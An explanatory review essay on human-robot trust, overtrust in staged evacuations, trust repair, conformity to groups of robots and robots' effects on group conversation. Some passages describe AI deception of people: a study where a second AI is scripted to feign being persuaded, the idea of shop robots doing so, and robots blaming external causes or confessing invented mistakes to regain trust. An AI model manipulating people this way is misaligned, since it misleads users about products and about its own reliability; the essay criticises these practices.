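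Far fewer people should be able to restart a robot. The worker who died in the robot cell in 2018 had asked an operator to restart the equipment. A remote supervisor may be unable to see someone kneeling behind a robot, and she has a reason to hurry when several other robots are waiting. Someone near the robot should have to confirm that everyone is clear before she can restart it.

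## When do people trust robots too much or too little?

People who trust a robot too much may press its stop button too late for it to help. Too little trust may lead people to stop the robot so often that it gets nothing done.

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a robot expects it to help with her goals, although she can't be sure it will and could be harmed if it doesn't. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, takes roughly this definition from Lee and See's work on automation. Reliance is behaviour, such as walking in front of the robot or letting it lift a patient. A worker may rely on a robot she distrusts because her employer gives her no choice. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is at a particular task, so a nurse might rightly trust a robot to fetch linen but not to lift a patient.

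Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, define over-trust as underestimating the chance that a robot's advice is wrong, the harm that would follow, or both. By this definition, a worker who knows exactly how often a humanoid falls could still trust it too much if she wrongly thinks a fall would only bruise her.

| Situation | Too much trust | Too little trust |
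|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a load towards a worker | She stays in its path, assuming that it has detected her | She keeps stopping it, and her colleagues carry the loads by hand |
| A robot asks its supervisor to approve a plan | She approves a dangerous plan without looking | She takes over a robot that was managing well and misses one in trouble |
| A robot points to an exit during a fire | People walk past a nearer, safe exit | People ignore the robot and walk into smoke that it has detected |

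### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it before and after they work with a robot. But *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) points out that people understand the words in trust questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is.

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* uses the percentage of people who follow a robot to an exit as a measure of their trust in it. Other studies record where people look or how fast their hearts beat. Heart rate would be hard to interpret in a burning building because it would rise whether or not people trusted the robot.

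Reported trust and behaviour don't always match. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Roesler and co-workers in which a robot's failures lowered participants' reported trust without a matching change in their speech behaviour. Perhaps the participants lost trust but kept talking as usual, or perhaps the questions made them dwell on failures that hadn't bothered them much. Behaviour also has causes other than trust, such as politeness or the lack of an alternative. A company that wants to know whether its staff trust a robot should therefore ask them as well as count how often they use it.

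Webb and Hunt describe an experiment that compared questionnaires and movement as measures of trust in a real group. Each of 22 people searched an area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots while a tracking system recorded everyone's movements. The researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. Changes in people's questionnaire answers correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking movement might therefore detect a loss of trust without anyone stopping work to fill in a form, but 22 people are too few to establish that.

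### What trust depends on

Hancock and colleagues combined many experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis, which Kalluri summarises. In the correlations below, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the studies compared with trust | Correlation | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.60 | 66 | 3,471 |
| Robot: other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 24 | 1,277 |
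| Human: ability | 0.27 | 12 | 618 |
| Human: characteristics, such as a tendency to trust | 0.22 | 19 | 1,032 |
| Setting: team | 0.27 | 8 | 483 |
| Setting: task | 0.17 | 13 | 577 |

Kalluri gives the total as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The rows add up to 142, so the larger figure may count some studies more than once. Teams have the least evidence, with only eight studies.

It is encouraging that a robot's performance affects people's trust the most, but their trust can still be too high or too low. If everyone overestimated every robot by the same amount, trust could still correlate perfectly with performance.

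Trust can also keep rising when a robot fails often. Kalluri reports from the meta-analysis that a failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. If a success adds one point and a failure removes 1.5, a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.75 points per task, and one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time gains 0.25. On this simple model, trust in both robots eventually reaches the top of the scale, although the second fails three times as often.

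People also learn much more about common failures than about rare ones. Kalluri cites research by Desai and co-workers in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. Twenty interactions are enough to learn that a robot often drops totes. But if it makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 interactions, there is a 98 per cent chance that the first 20 will include none. So people who have seen a robot do its ordinary work well still have little evidence that it is safe to stand close to it.

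### Following a robot that had just got lost

The best-known experiment on over-trust used a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each volunteer to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

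While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked doorway they had both come in through. All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly.

The institute reports 42 volunteers in total, some of whom took part in tests of other failures. For several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

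The main result is striking, but the groups were small. If all 13 people who saw the robot perform badly followed it, the true share of people who would refuse could still be as high as a fifth. Most of the volunteers were students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They might also reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot knew where the smoke was, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms, although this is a weaker explanation for what happened with the dark room.

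In the team's earlier virtual experiments, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of danger may increase over-trust, or that people in danger hand some responsibility to the robot. A later preregistered study, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and levels of trust. This makes it less likely that the virtual environment itself explains the difference. The study tested whether people would follow a robot to a distant, unfamiliar exit, so it supports the 2016 result on that point more than on the effect of earlier mistakes.

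Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual experiment to address the objection about obedience. The robot tells participants that they can go anywhere and use any exit, and lets them practise doing so. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated gunman attacks. It then advises participants to hide, and later tries to lead them towards the gunman and away from exits that other people have used to escape. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the attack begins, to show what people do without its advice. The researchers report that behaviour in their virtual emergencies resembles behaviour in the physical ones, but they give no figures for how many people followed the robot.

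They also report that people in their earlier physical experiments were particularly likely to follow robots with a more human shape. But Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot arm more than a humanoid. A human shape may matter more when a robot gives directions than when it handles objects.

In all of these experiments, the volunteer had no companions to consult. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation experiment in which most people followed the crowd when it and the robot went different ways. The 2016 result therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a full building. A crowd could protect people from a robot's mistake, or draw them away from the only safe exit.

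In simulated evacuations with computer-generated bystanders, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot instead of the crowd if it explained itself, even when the explanation contained no useful information. If uninformative explanations can persuade people, designers can't assume that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### Repairing trust after a failure or a refusal

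A robot can try to regain trust by apologising, explaining, promising to do better or actually doing better. Webb and Hunt find mixed results for the three verbal methods in earlier research, with no method clearly the best. Kalluri describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the verbal methods fully restored trust after three failures.

A robot can also lose trust by doing the right thing. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when called. It was helping someone else out of the building, but the player could not see this. Half the players received the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. Either way, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

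The game repeatedly asked players how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Message | Just before the refusal | At the refusal | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who received it later regained 98 per cent of what they had lost, compared with 51 per cent for the others. Much of the others' recovery probably came from the robot's later help, since they had heard no good reason for its absence.

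On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, the explanation made much less difference. Scores fell by 6.4 points without it and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues treat only the first fall as statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size, so the questionnaire adds little evidence that explaining helps. The game also required players to use the robot for some fires, so they could not show distrust by working alone.

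The robot's explanation was true, but the players had no way to check it, and a false one might have worked just as well. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to something outside the robot. If designers choose explanations by how much trust they restore, they will be tempted to have robots blame the floor or the network whatever the real cause. An explanation is more useful for judging how much to trust a robot if people can learn from it when the same failure could happen again, or if they can check it, for example because the robot shows the player where the other person was.

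The timing of trust repair also matters, but the findings are hard to reconcile. Webb and Hunt report that apologies work better soon after a failure. But Webb and colleagues cite a simulated evacuation in which more people followed the robot when it tried to repair trust during the emergency than when it did so after its mistake. People may find a reason to trust the robot more persuasive when they have to decide whether to follow it, though an emergency is also a bad time to examine that reason.

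### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust rather than try to restore full trust after every setback. How much trust is sufficient depends on the task. A team needs little trust to let a slow robot map an empty building alone, but it would need a great deal to let an unreliable drone fly alone near civilians.

Webb and Hunt propose a system that estimates trust during a mission from signs such as how often people override the robot or how far away from it they stand, then compares the estimate with the level of trust the next task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can explain itself, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot. If trust is too high, the robot can warn that it may not be able to do the task. Webb and Hunt would have people make morally difficult decisions, such as whether to abandon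 a search to help a civilian.

With this approach, a rescue team can keep using a robot for simple jobs after it has failed at a hard one, without persuading everyone that it is trustworthy in general. But taking control requires attention, and someone supervising ten robots has little to spare.

The estimates could also be misleading. People who rarely override a robot may have good reason to trust it, or they may have stopped watching it. If they start to override it more often, they may have noticed a real fault, in which case the robot shouldn't try to win back their trust. The system therefore needs an independent measure of how well the robot is working, and it shouldn't try to raise trust when that measure is falling. Webb and Hunt only outline such a system, so we don't yet know whether it would help a real team work better.

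### When one robot fails, do people blame the others?

Workers often have to judge a new robot by what they know of similar ones. Webb and Hunt note that people who have never worked with a robot may judge it by their experience with the organisation that supplied it, such as the fire service. Nguyen and colleagues find little research on how trust changes when people work with several humanoids.

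People are sometimes right to extend their trust or distrust of one robot to the rest of its fleet. Suppose one of ten robots hits a shelf because of a software update that all ten received. A worker should then be wary of all ten. If the cause was a loose joint, she should be wary only of that robot. She can see each robot's colour and hear its voice, but she can't see its software version or when a technician last checked its joints. Operators could help by telling staff which robots share the fault.

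Voice and wording strongly affect whether people think of several robots as one. In an experiment by Bejarano and colleagues, three robots spoke at the same time in the same voice and called themselves "we". Participants thought a single identity controlled all three. Williams and colleagues showed that people can also trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees. For example, someone might trust a familiar voice assistant but not the unfamiliar robot it has just started to control.

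Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case of two identities in one robot. Their paper, *Meet My Sidekick!*, describes both of these studies. They used a wheeled robot with a camera head and an arm. A third of the participants met one character, Ping. Another third met Ping and Pong, who supposedly shared the whole robot. For the rest, Ping controlled the head and base, Pong controlled the arm, and each character had its own loudspeaker. The researchers then had the robot make mistakes, such as dropping a block during a sorting task and sweeping a shared arrangement of blocks off a table.

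After the sorting task, eight of the 12 people who met the divided robot blamed Pong alone, while eight of the 12 who thought Ping and Pong shared the robot blamed both. For the swept blocks, seven people in the first group blamed Pong alone and seven in the second blamed both, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues suggest that people saw the second mistake as a joint one because the robot had turned its base and moved its arm.

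Participants separated blame between Ping and Pong more easily than they separated trust. In the main analysis, the researchers found no evidence that dividing the robot protected trust in Ping. Four participants seemed to have confused the two names. When the researchers swapped those participants' answers, ratings of Pong's reliability fell after the mistakes, while Ping's did not clearly change. This is weak evidence because the researchers decided to swap the answers after seeing them, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with clearer names.

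Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could present a robot as several characters and give the tasks most likely to fail to a minor one, so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. If that character controls the arm, this would be reasonable as long as the arm fails independently of the robot's other parts. But if one faulty camera feeds both the arm and the navigation system, a worker who blames only the arm's character will still trust the navigation and keep standing in front of the moving base.

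### Being safe and feeling safe

A worker may be frightened of a robot arm that swings quickly behind a laser scanner, even though it would stop in time if she stepped forward. She may feel safer next to a humanoid that is standing quietly, although it could fall on her if its balance controller failed.

Perceived safety depends on comfort, trust and a sense of control, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues review. *But where are you going* cites studies in which faster robot movements raised people's anxiety and workload, especially at close range. Slowing down near people therefore often improves both physical and perceived safety. But engineers who measure only forces and distances won't know how people feel. Nguyen and colleagues describe a controller that cut violations of a robot arm's safety zone about tenfold, but the study didn't measure whether people felt safer.

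Making a robot's intentions clear does not necessarily make people feel safer either. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues compared three kinds of arm movement. Functional motion just reaches the goal without a collision. Predictable motion takes the efficient path that people would expect if they knew the goal. Legible motion exaggerates the path so people can work out the goal early.

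To plan a legible path, the robot estimates how likely an observer is to guess each goal *G* from the movement so far:

P(*G*) ∝ prior chance of *G* × exp(−extra cost of the path if the goal is *G*)

The extra cost is the cost of the movement so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching *G* from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching *G* from the start. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of a pair, and an observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal. Partway along the efficient path, the extra cost might be 0 for the right cup and 0.2 for the left, which gives the right cup a probability of 55 per cent. If the arm swings wide to the right, the extra costs might be 0.2 and 2.2, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. The planner chooses the path with the highest average probability for the true goal, giving more weight to the early part of the movement.

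Eighteen people each filled tea orders with a robot that used all three kinds of motion. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When two cups stood close together, people recognised the goal 33 per cent faster with legible than with predictable motion. They did not finish the whole task significantly faster, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check that they had guessed correctly.

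Participants rated legible and predictable motion as equally safe and comfortable. They gave lower ratings to functional motion, which could look erratic, yet most kept working while the arm moved this way. Dragan and colleagues suspect that being in a laboratory made participants trust the arm too much.

The experiment involved one person and one robot. In a group, a movement that is clear from one side of a table may be ambiguous from the other, and an arm that swings wide to help one worker may come closer to another. A flashing light can warn people on every side that the robot is about to move, but it doesn't show them which cup the robot is reaching for.

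## Do people follow the opinion of a group of robots?

Suppose a worker thinks she saw someone kneel down behind a shelf, but three robots tell her the aisle is empty. She might trust her eyes if only one robot disagreed with her, but three could make her doubt what she saw. Changing one's answer or behaviour to match a group's is called conformity. Psychologists have studied it among people since the 1950s, and over the past dozen years several teams have repeated their experiments with robots.

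### Asch's lines

In Solomon Asch's experiment, a volunteer sat with several people who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched its length. People working alone got it right 99 per cent of the time. But in 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer spoke.

When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer in Asch's experiments, volunteers gave it too about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure as 32 per cent, citing Asch's 1951 report, while *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives 37 per cent, citing his 1956 report. A quarter of the volunteers never conformed.

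Conformity depends more on agreement within the group than on the group's size. According to Vollmer and colleagues, conformity changes little once the group has about four members, but it drops sharply if even one member gives a different answer. Conformity also drops when volunteers write their answers privately.

Privacy matters because people conform for two reasons. In informational conformity, a person takes the group's answer as evidence of what is true, which can be sensible if she is unsure. In normative conformity, she goes along with the group to be accepted, even if she thinks it is wrong. Asch's lines were so easy to judge that psychologists usually explain his results by the wish to fit in. A worker who follows robots because she thinks they know better needs more accurate information about them, while one who feels awkward contradicting them needs a private way to object.

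### Snap, Crackle and Pop

In *A peer pressure experiment* (2014), Brandstetter and co-workers had people judge lines and answer language questions alongside four 58-centimetre humanoid Nao robots. Nearly 50 people took part, one at a time, according to Scoop's *UC researchers believe robots can persuade people to conform* (2014). That announcement described the results as promising, but the paper published six months later reported that people conformed to human groups and not to robots. In *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (2016), Beckner, Racz and colleagues found the same when people had to form the past tense of English verbs.

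Salomons and colleagues got a different result with a task that had no obvious answer. Thirty people each played a picture game with three MyKeepon robots, which are 15 centimetres tall and shaped like snowmen. A fourth robot, on a screen, gave a word such as "lonely", and the player chose which of six drawings fitted it best. Half the players then saw how many votes each drawing had received. Everyone could change their choice before the fourth robot announced the correct answer.

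In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same plausible drawing, always one that the player had not chosen. Players who could see the votes switched to the robots' drawing in 29 per cent of these rounds (26 of 90), while those who couldn't changed their answers in 6 per cent (5 of 90).

Most of the switching looks like informational conformity, in which people go along with a group because they think it may be right. In one round every player chose the same drawing, a hand holding a tornado for the word "control", and nobody switched. After following the robots to a right answer, players followed them again in the next such round 55 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent after a wrong answer. When asked why they had switched, most said that the robots seemed clever or that a majority is usually right. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues later ran a similar game with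 63 people and concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots also cause normative conformity, in which people go along with a group to fit in.

Vollmer and colleagues used Asch's line test with 60 adults, who judged the lines alone, with three other people, or with three Nao robots. The other people made the adults less accurate, but the robots did not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at their school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. When the robots gave wrong answers, the children with them made more mistakes than the children working alone, and 74 per cent of these mistakes matched the robots' answer.

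Some of the children's mistakes probably matched the robots' answers by chance, since each round had only two wrong lines to choose from. If the 26 per cent of mistakes that didn't match were random, about another 26 per cent would have matched by chance. That would leave roughly half of the children's mistakes due to following the robots.

Children tested with the robots did no worse than the others when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. The children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but point out that robots outside the laboratory will usually belong to someone too. The experiment had no group in which other children gave the wrong answers, so it can't show whether children follow robots as readily as they follow each other.

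### Why the results conflict

Salomons and colleagues think the task explains the difference. People have a reason to distrust a robot that is plainly wrong about a line, but they have no such evidence against its choice of drawing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brandstetter's team also used some ambiguous lines and still found no significant effect of the robots.

The picture game also made it easier to conform. Players answered twice, so they had an obvious chance to reconsider, and they never had to say anything they knew to be false. Because a robot decided which drawing was correct, players may reasonably have thought other robots would be good at guessing its choice.

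The adults in Vollmer's experiment may have conformed slightly without the researchers detecting it. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect and a lower chance of detecting a small one.

Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults might respond more to robots their own size, but none of these experiments used anything like a full-size warehouse humanoid. Little of this research had involved industrial robots when Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023) proposed an Asch experiment with them in *Asch Meets HRI*.

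A single person also rarely faces a group of robots. *Adults still can't resist* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that robots will more often be a minority among people, and reports that a robot in that position can cause normative conformity even in adults.

### Two robots and a question of values

Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, used physical robots and questions about human values. Each of 17 people sat between two Furhat robots, which are humanoid heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the person chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. Both robots then gave their answers, and the person could keep or change their own. The researchers had picked sets that an earlier group of volunteers found hard to classify.

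When both robots disagreed with them, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of trials (15 of 66). When one robot disagreed and the other agreed, people changed their answers in only 4 of about 200 trials. A single dissenter similarly weakened the group's influence in Asch's experiments.

One robot talked about what the pictures meant for human life, such as how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other described colours and other visible features. Most participants could tell which robot seemed to understand values. They looked at it more while it was speaking, but they were no more likely to follow its opinion.

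The sample was small, and everyone in it studied or worked in the building where the experiment took place. The statistical test also assumed the trials were independent, although a few easily swayed people could have made most of the 15 changes. There was no comparison group facing two people instead of robots, so we can't tell whether 23 per cent is high or low for this task.

### Advice on a screen

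Two other recent experiments used text on a screen, so they can't show what a robot's body adds. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people chatted with an AI that encouraged them to eat better. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as another listener. Yuu began sceptical, then either was persuaded in the third exchange or stayed unconvinced.

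People who had first chatted with Yuu about their daily habits changed their attitude to eating by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, if Yuu was convinced than if it wasn't. At least as much of this difference came from an unconvinced Yuu reducing the change as from a convinced Yuu increasing it. People who talked only to the persuader changed by 0.36 points more than those with an unconvinced Yuu. Compared with talking only to the persuader, a convinced Yuu added about 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant, and it added nothing when people hadn't chatted with Yuu first.

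Participants also reported becoming much more persuaded when Yuu gave in. However, they rated their earlier messages after the conversation, when they already knew what Yuu had decided.

GPT-4.1 generated the lines for both the persuader and Yuu. A shop could use two robots in the same way, with one recommending a product and the other pretending to be persuaded. A customer could then mistake the second robot's scripted change of mind for evidence that the product is good.

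*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from AIs that really differed from one another. In the main study, 260 people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a separate prediction model that was exactly 70 per cent accurate, while people on their own averaged 64 per cent.

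Three AIs improved people's accuracy more than one did on the income and dating tasks, but five brought no further gain. With five, people's willingness to give up their own answer depended heavily on how far the AIs agreed:

| How the five AIs divided | Income: switched to the majority | Reoffending: switched | Dating: switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
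| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter clearly reduced switching on the last two tasks, though the drop for income was not statistically significant. Following a unanimous group was often sensible, because unanimous AIs were usually right, but people also followed them when they were wrong. On the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 60 per cent of the time when one of the three agreed with them.

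In a second study with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style. People relied on them no more than on the plain versions.

### Ten robots, one opinion

Several advisers are better than one if they make different mistakes. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three is right 78 per cent of the time, and among five, 84 per cent. Ten robots that run the same model on the same data will all make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

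Suppose the worker in the aisle has no idea whether it is clear, and every robot she asks says it is. If the robots are independent, each answer multiplies the odds that the aisle is clear by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, but if they are copies of one model, only the first answer changes the odds.

| Robots reporting a clear aisle | Chance it is clear if they are independent | Chance it is clear if they share one model and its data |
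|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70% |

The mistake is worse if she has evidence of her own. Say she is 90 per cent sure that she saw someone go in. One robot's report should reduce that to about 79 per cent, so she should still go and look. If she hears ten copies and counts them as independent, she will put the chance that someone is there at about 1 in 530, and probably won't look.

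Real fleets usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Robots with the same model but different views of the aisle can add information, because one may see behind the shelf. For averages of equally correlated estimates, statisticians use a simple formula, in which *n* is the number of robots and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

effective number of opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

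If the robots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten robots provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide slightly less than two would. Buying robots from several makers may lower the correlation, but it won't remove it if their models fail in the same situations or the robots all use the same map.

People can't easily tell when one program controls a group of robots. Snap, Crackle and Pop had different voices and eye colours, and the experimenter addressed them as individuals, but the children who followed their answers were following a single script run by software on one laptop.

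### Children and others who are easily influenced

Children are likely to meet robots in shops and schools, where a company chooses what the robots recommend. Vollmer and colleagues ask whether product recommendations from robots would influence people more than ordinary advertising. They call for a discussion of protective rules, but note that conformity can also help children in education or health care. For example, seeing three robots wash their hands before a meal might encourage children to do the same.

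The same robots could also mislead a child by accident. If a fleet's shared model wrongly treats a loading bay as safe, a child may see several robots cross it and follow. Software that checks each robot's spoken advice would not catch this, because the robots have said nothing.

Researchers know less about other groups. Vollmer and colleagues call for experiments with more age groups, including older people, since an average for adults aged 18 to 69 may not apply to someone aged 85. People who have reason to doubt their own judgement may also be more open to informational conformity, which could include a resident with memory problems or a capable worker on her first day. A parent or colleague who disagrees aloud with the robots might help, judging by how much one ally helped in the adult experiments, but these studies did not test this with children.

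### What designers can do

The most direct remedy is to tell people that the robots share a source. If ten robots rely on one model and one map, one robot can report for all of them and say which camera the information came from. Giving the robots the same voice may also help, since people in the earlier experiment by Bejarano and colleagues attributed a single identity to robots that shared a voice. These experiments did not test whether telling people about the shared source reduces conformity, and people may forget it once several robots are talking.

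Robots should also ask for the person's view before giving their own. This records what she thought before anyone influenced her, so a supervisor can investigate any disagreement. It doesn't prevent conformity, because in the studies by Salomons, Pusceddu and Tsuchiya, people answered first and many still changed their answers.

Varying the order of speaking is most useful when several people are present. In Asch's set-up, the volunteer always heard a unanimous group before answering. If people sometimes speak before the robots, a worker with doubts may hear a colleague express the same doubts. Changing the order among ten robots that run copies of the same model only changes which one gives their shared answer first.

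Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views. This works if the minority view comes from a different model or sensor, such as a laser scanner that detects something the cameras missed. Designers shouldn't program one copy to disagree just to make people think, because that would be as misleading as Yuu's scripted change of opinion. If the fleet has only one opinion, it's better to give it to the worker once, along with how often it is wrong, and let her look behind the shelf.

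## How does a robot change the way people treat each other?

In most of the conformity experiments, one person faced several robots. At work there will often be several people, and a robot can affect how they treat one another even if nobody adopts its opinions. Two colleagues may chat less once a robot carries parts between their benches, or talk more because they have to sort out its mistakes.

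*Robots in Groups and Teams* (Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 101 studies, published up to April 2019, in which at least two people interacted with a robot at the same time. More than half took place outside the laboratory, in places such as museums, shopping malls, schools and care homes. Few of the studies involved adults at work. About twice as many studies involved children in schools as people in workplaces and homes combined.

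People often treat a robot differently when they have company. In one of the reviewed studies, university students were three times as likely to let a robot into and out of their locked dormitory when they were in a group as when they were alone. In others, pairs and groups of three competed harder against robots than individuals did. Children in groups of three remembered less of the stories robots told them than children who listened alone, probably because they were also paying attention to each other. Robots also affected how people interacted. Older people in care homes, for example, talked more with each other when a robot was there.

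*Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reviews only robots meant to change how people in a group interact. The 116 papers it covers describe 89 different ideas, such as a robot that helps children settle a fight over a toy. Researchers had tried 68 of the ideas with participants, mostly in laboratories, and 24 teams reported significant effects. Of the teams that ran user tests, 18 per cent had no control group.

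### A robot that owns up to mistakes

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the better experiments. The researchers put 153 people into groups of three, and each group played 30 rounds of a tablet game with a small Nao humanoid robot. Every player, including the robot, had to lay eight pieces of railway along the most efficient route. If one player failed, the whole team failed the round.

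At the end of each round, the robot made a vulnerable comment, made a neutral comment about the task or said nothing, depending on which condition the group was in. The vulnerable comments included admissions of mistakes, personal stories and jokes.

| Robot's comments | Average talk per person over the game | Share of talk addressed to other people, not the robot | Average gap between a person's share of the talk and an equal third |
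|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 seconds | 88% | 9 percentage points |
| Neutral | 124 seconds | 89% | 9 percentage points |
| None | 120 seconds | 94% | 17 percentage points |

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked roughly twice as much as people in other groups, and mostly to each other. They also described their groups as more positive and fun, but not more supportive. What the robot said therefore seems to have affected how much people talked, while how evenly they shared the conversation depended on whether the robot spoke at all.

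Traeger and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a talking robot may even out a conversation. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had a robot. A humanoid that never comments on the game might be awkward enough to make some people go quiet. A fourth condition, with three people and no robot, would have shown whether the talking robots made the conversation more balanced or the silent one made it less so.

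Nearly three-quarters of the participants barely knew their teammates, so the robot may mostly have helped them get comfortable with each other. A crew that has shared a shift for years needs less of that help. In a warehouse, scripting a robot to confess to mistakes it hasn't made would also make it harder for the people beside it to judge how reliable it is.

### When the robot encourages someone, others may stop

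A robot can change a conversation without speaking or having a face. Sebo and colleagues' review describes Micbot, a microphone that swivels during a discussion. Tennent and colleagues, who built it, found that it made participation more balanced when three people had to make a decision together.

Balanced participation is easy to measure but may not be what a team needs. In an experiment that Weisswange and colleagues describe, either a loudspeaker or a robot with a face on its screen helped groups make a decision. The robot produced more balanced participation but did not significantly improve agreement, speed or satisfaction with the choice. Four-fifths of the 89 ideas in the review had goals based partly on measures such as how evenly people spoke or how often they interacted.

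Equal talking time can be a bad sign. If only one of three workers saw a robot nearly hit somebody, she should do most of the talking at the next meeting.

Support from a robot can also replace support from people. Sebo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, created an outsider in each of 39 groups of three. Two people spent 15 minutes in one room with a robot, ranking household items by how useful they would be for survival, while the third did the same in another room with a different robot. The outsider then joined the other two and their robot for a 30-minute round.

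The robot was a Jibo, a talking tabletop device 28 centimetres tall. In some groups it only answered questions, while in others it also offered hints, murmured "mm hmm" and praised people by name, as in "good idea George". It divided this support equally among the three people. Outsiders spoke more after the robot praised them. But in groups with the supportive robot, the two insiders gave the outsider fewer signs of listening, such as "yeah" or "uh huh", than insiders did in groups where the robot only answered questions.

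Sebo and colleagues suggest that the robot reduced the insiders' sense that they ought to encourage the newcomer. A simpler possibility is that the robot's replies, which often came a few seconds late and sometimes interrupted people, filled the pauses in which an insider would have said "yeah". Either way, the newcomer got less encouragement from the people she had to work with, even though the robot gave her more. If a company gave every new employee an encouraging robot, new staff might speak up more in meetings but still feel that their colleagues had not welcomed them.

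### Unequal shares and exclusion

Robots that hand out parts or assign jobs can damage relations between people without speaking. In an experiment by Malte Jung and co-workers, a robot arm gave blocks to pairs of people building towers. When the robot divided the blocks unequally, people were less satisfied with their relationship with their partner, even though the partner had not decided how to divide them.

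A robot that divides work unevenly could also cause resentment between warehouse workers. Suppose it brings most of the light totes to one worker because she stands nearer to the conveyor. Her colleague lifts the heavy ones all day, and may come to resent her as well as the robot. If a supervisor can see from the software why the work is divided this way, they can change it. If the division comes from a learned model because it moves the most totes an hour, nobody may notice the unfairness until the two workers have stopped speaking to each other.

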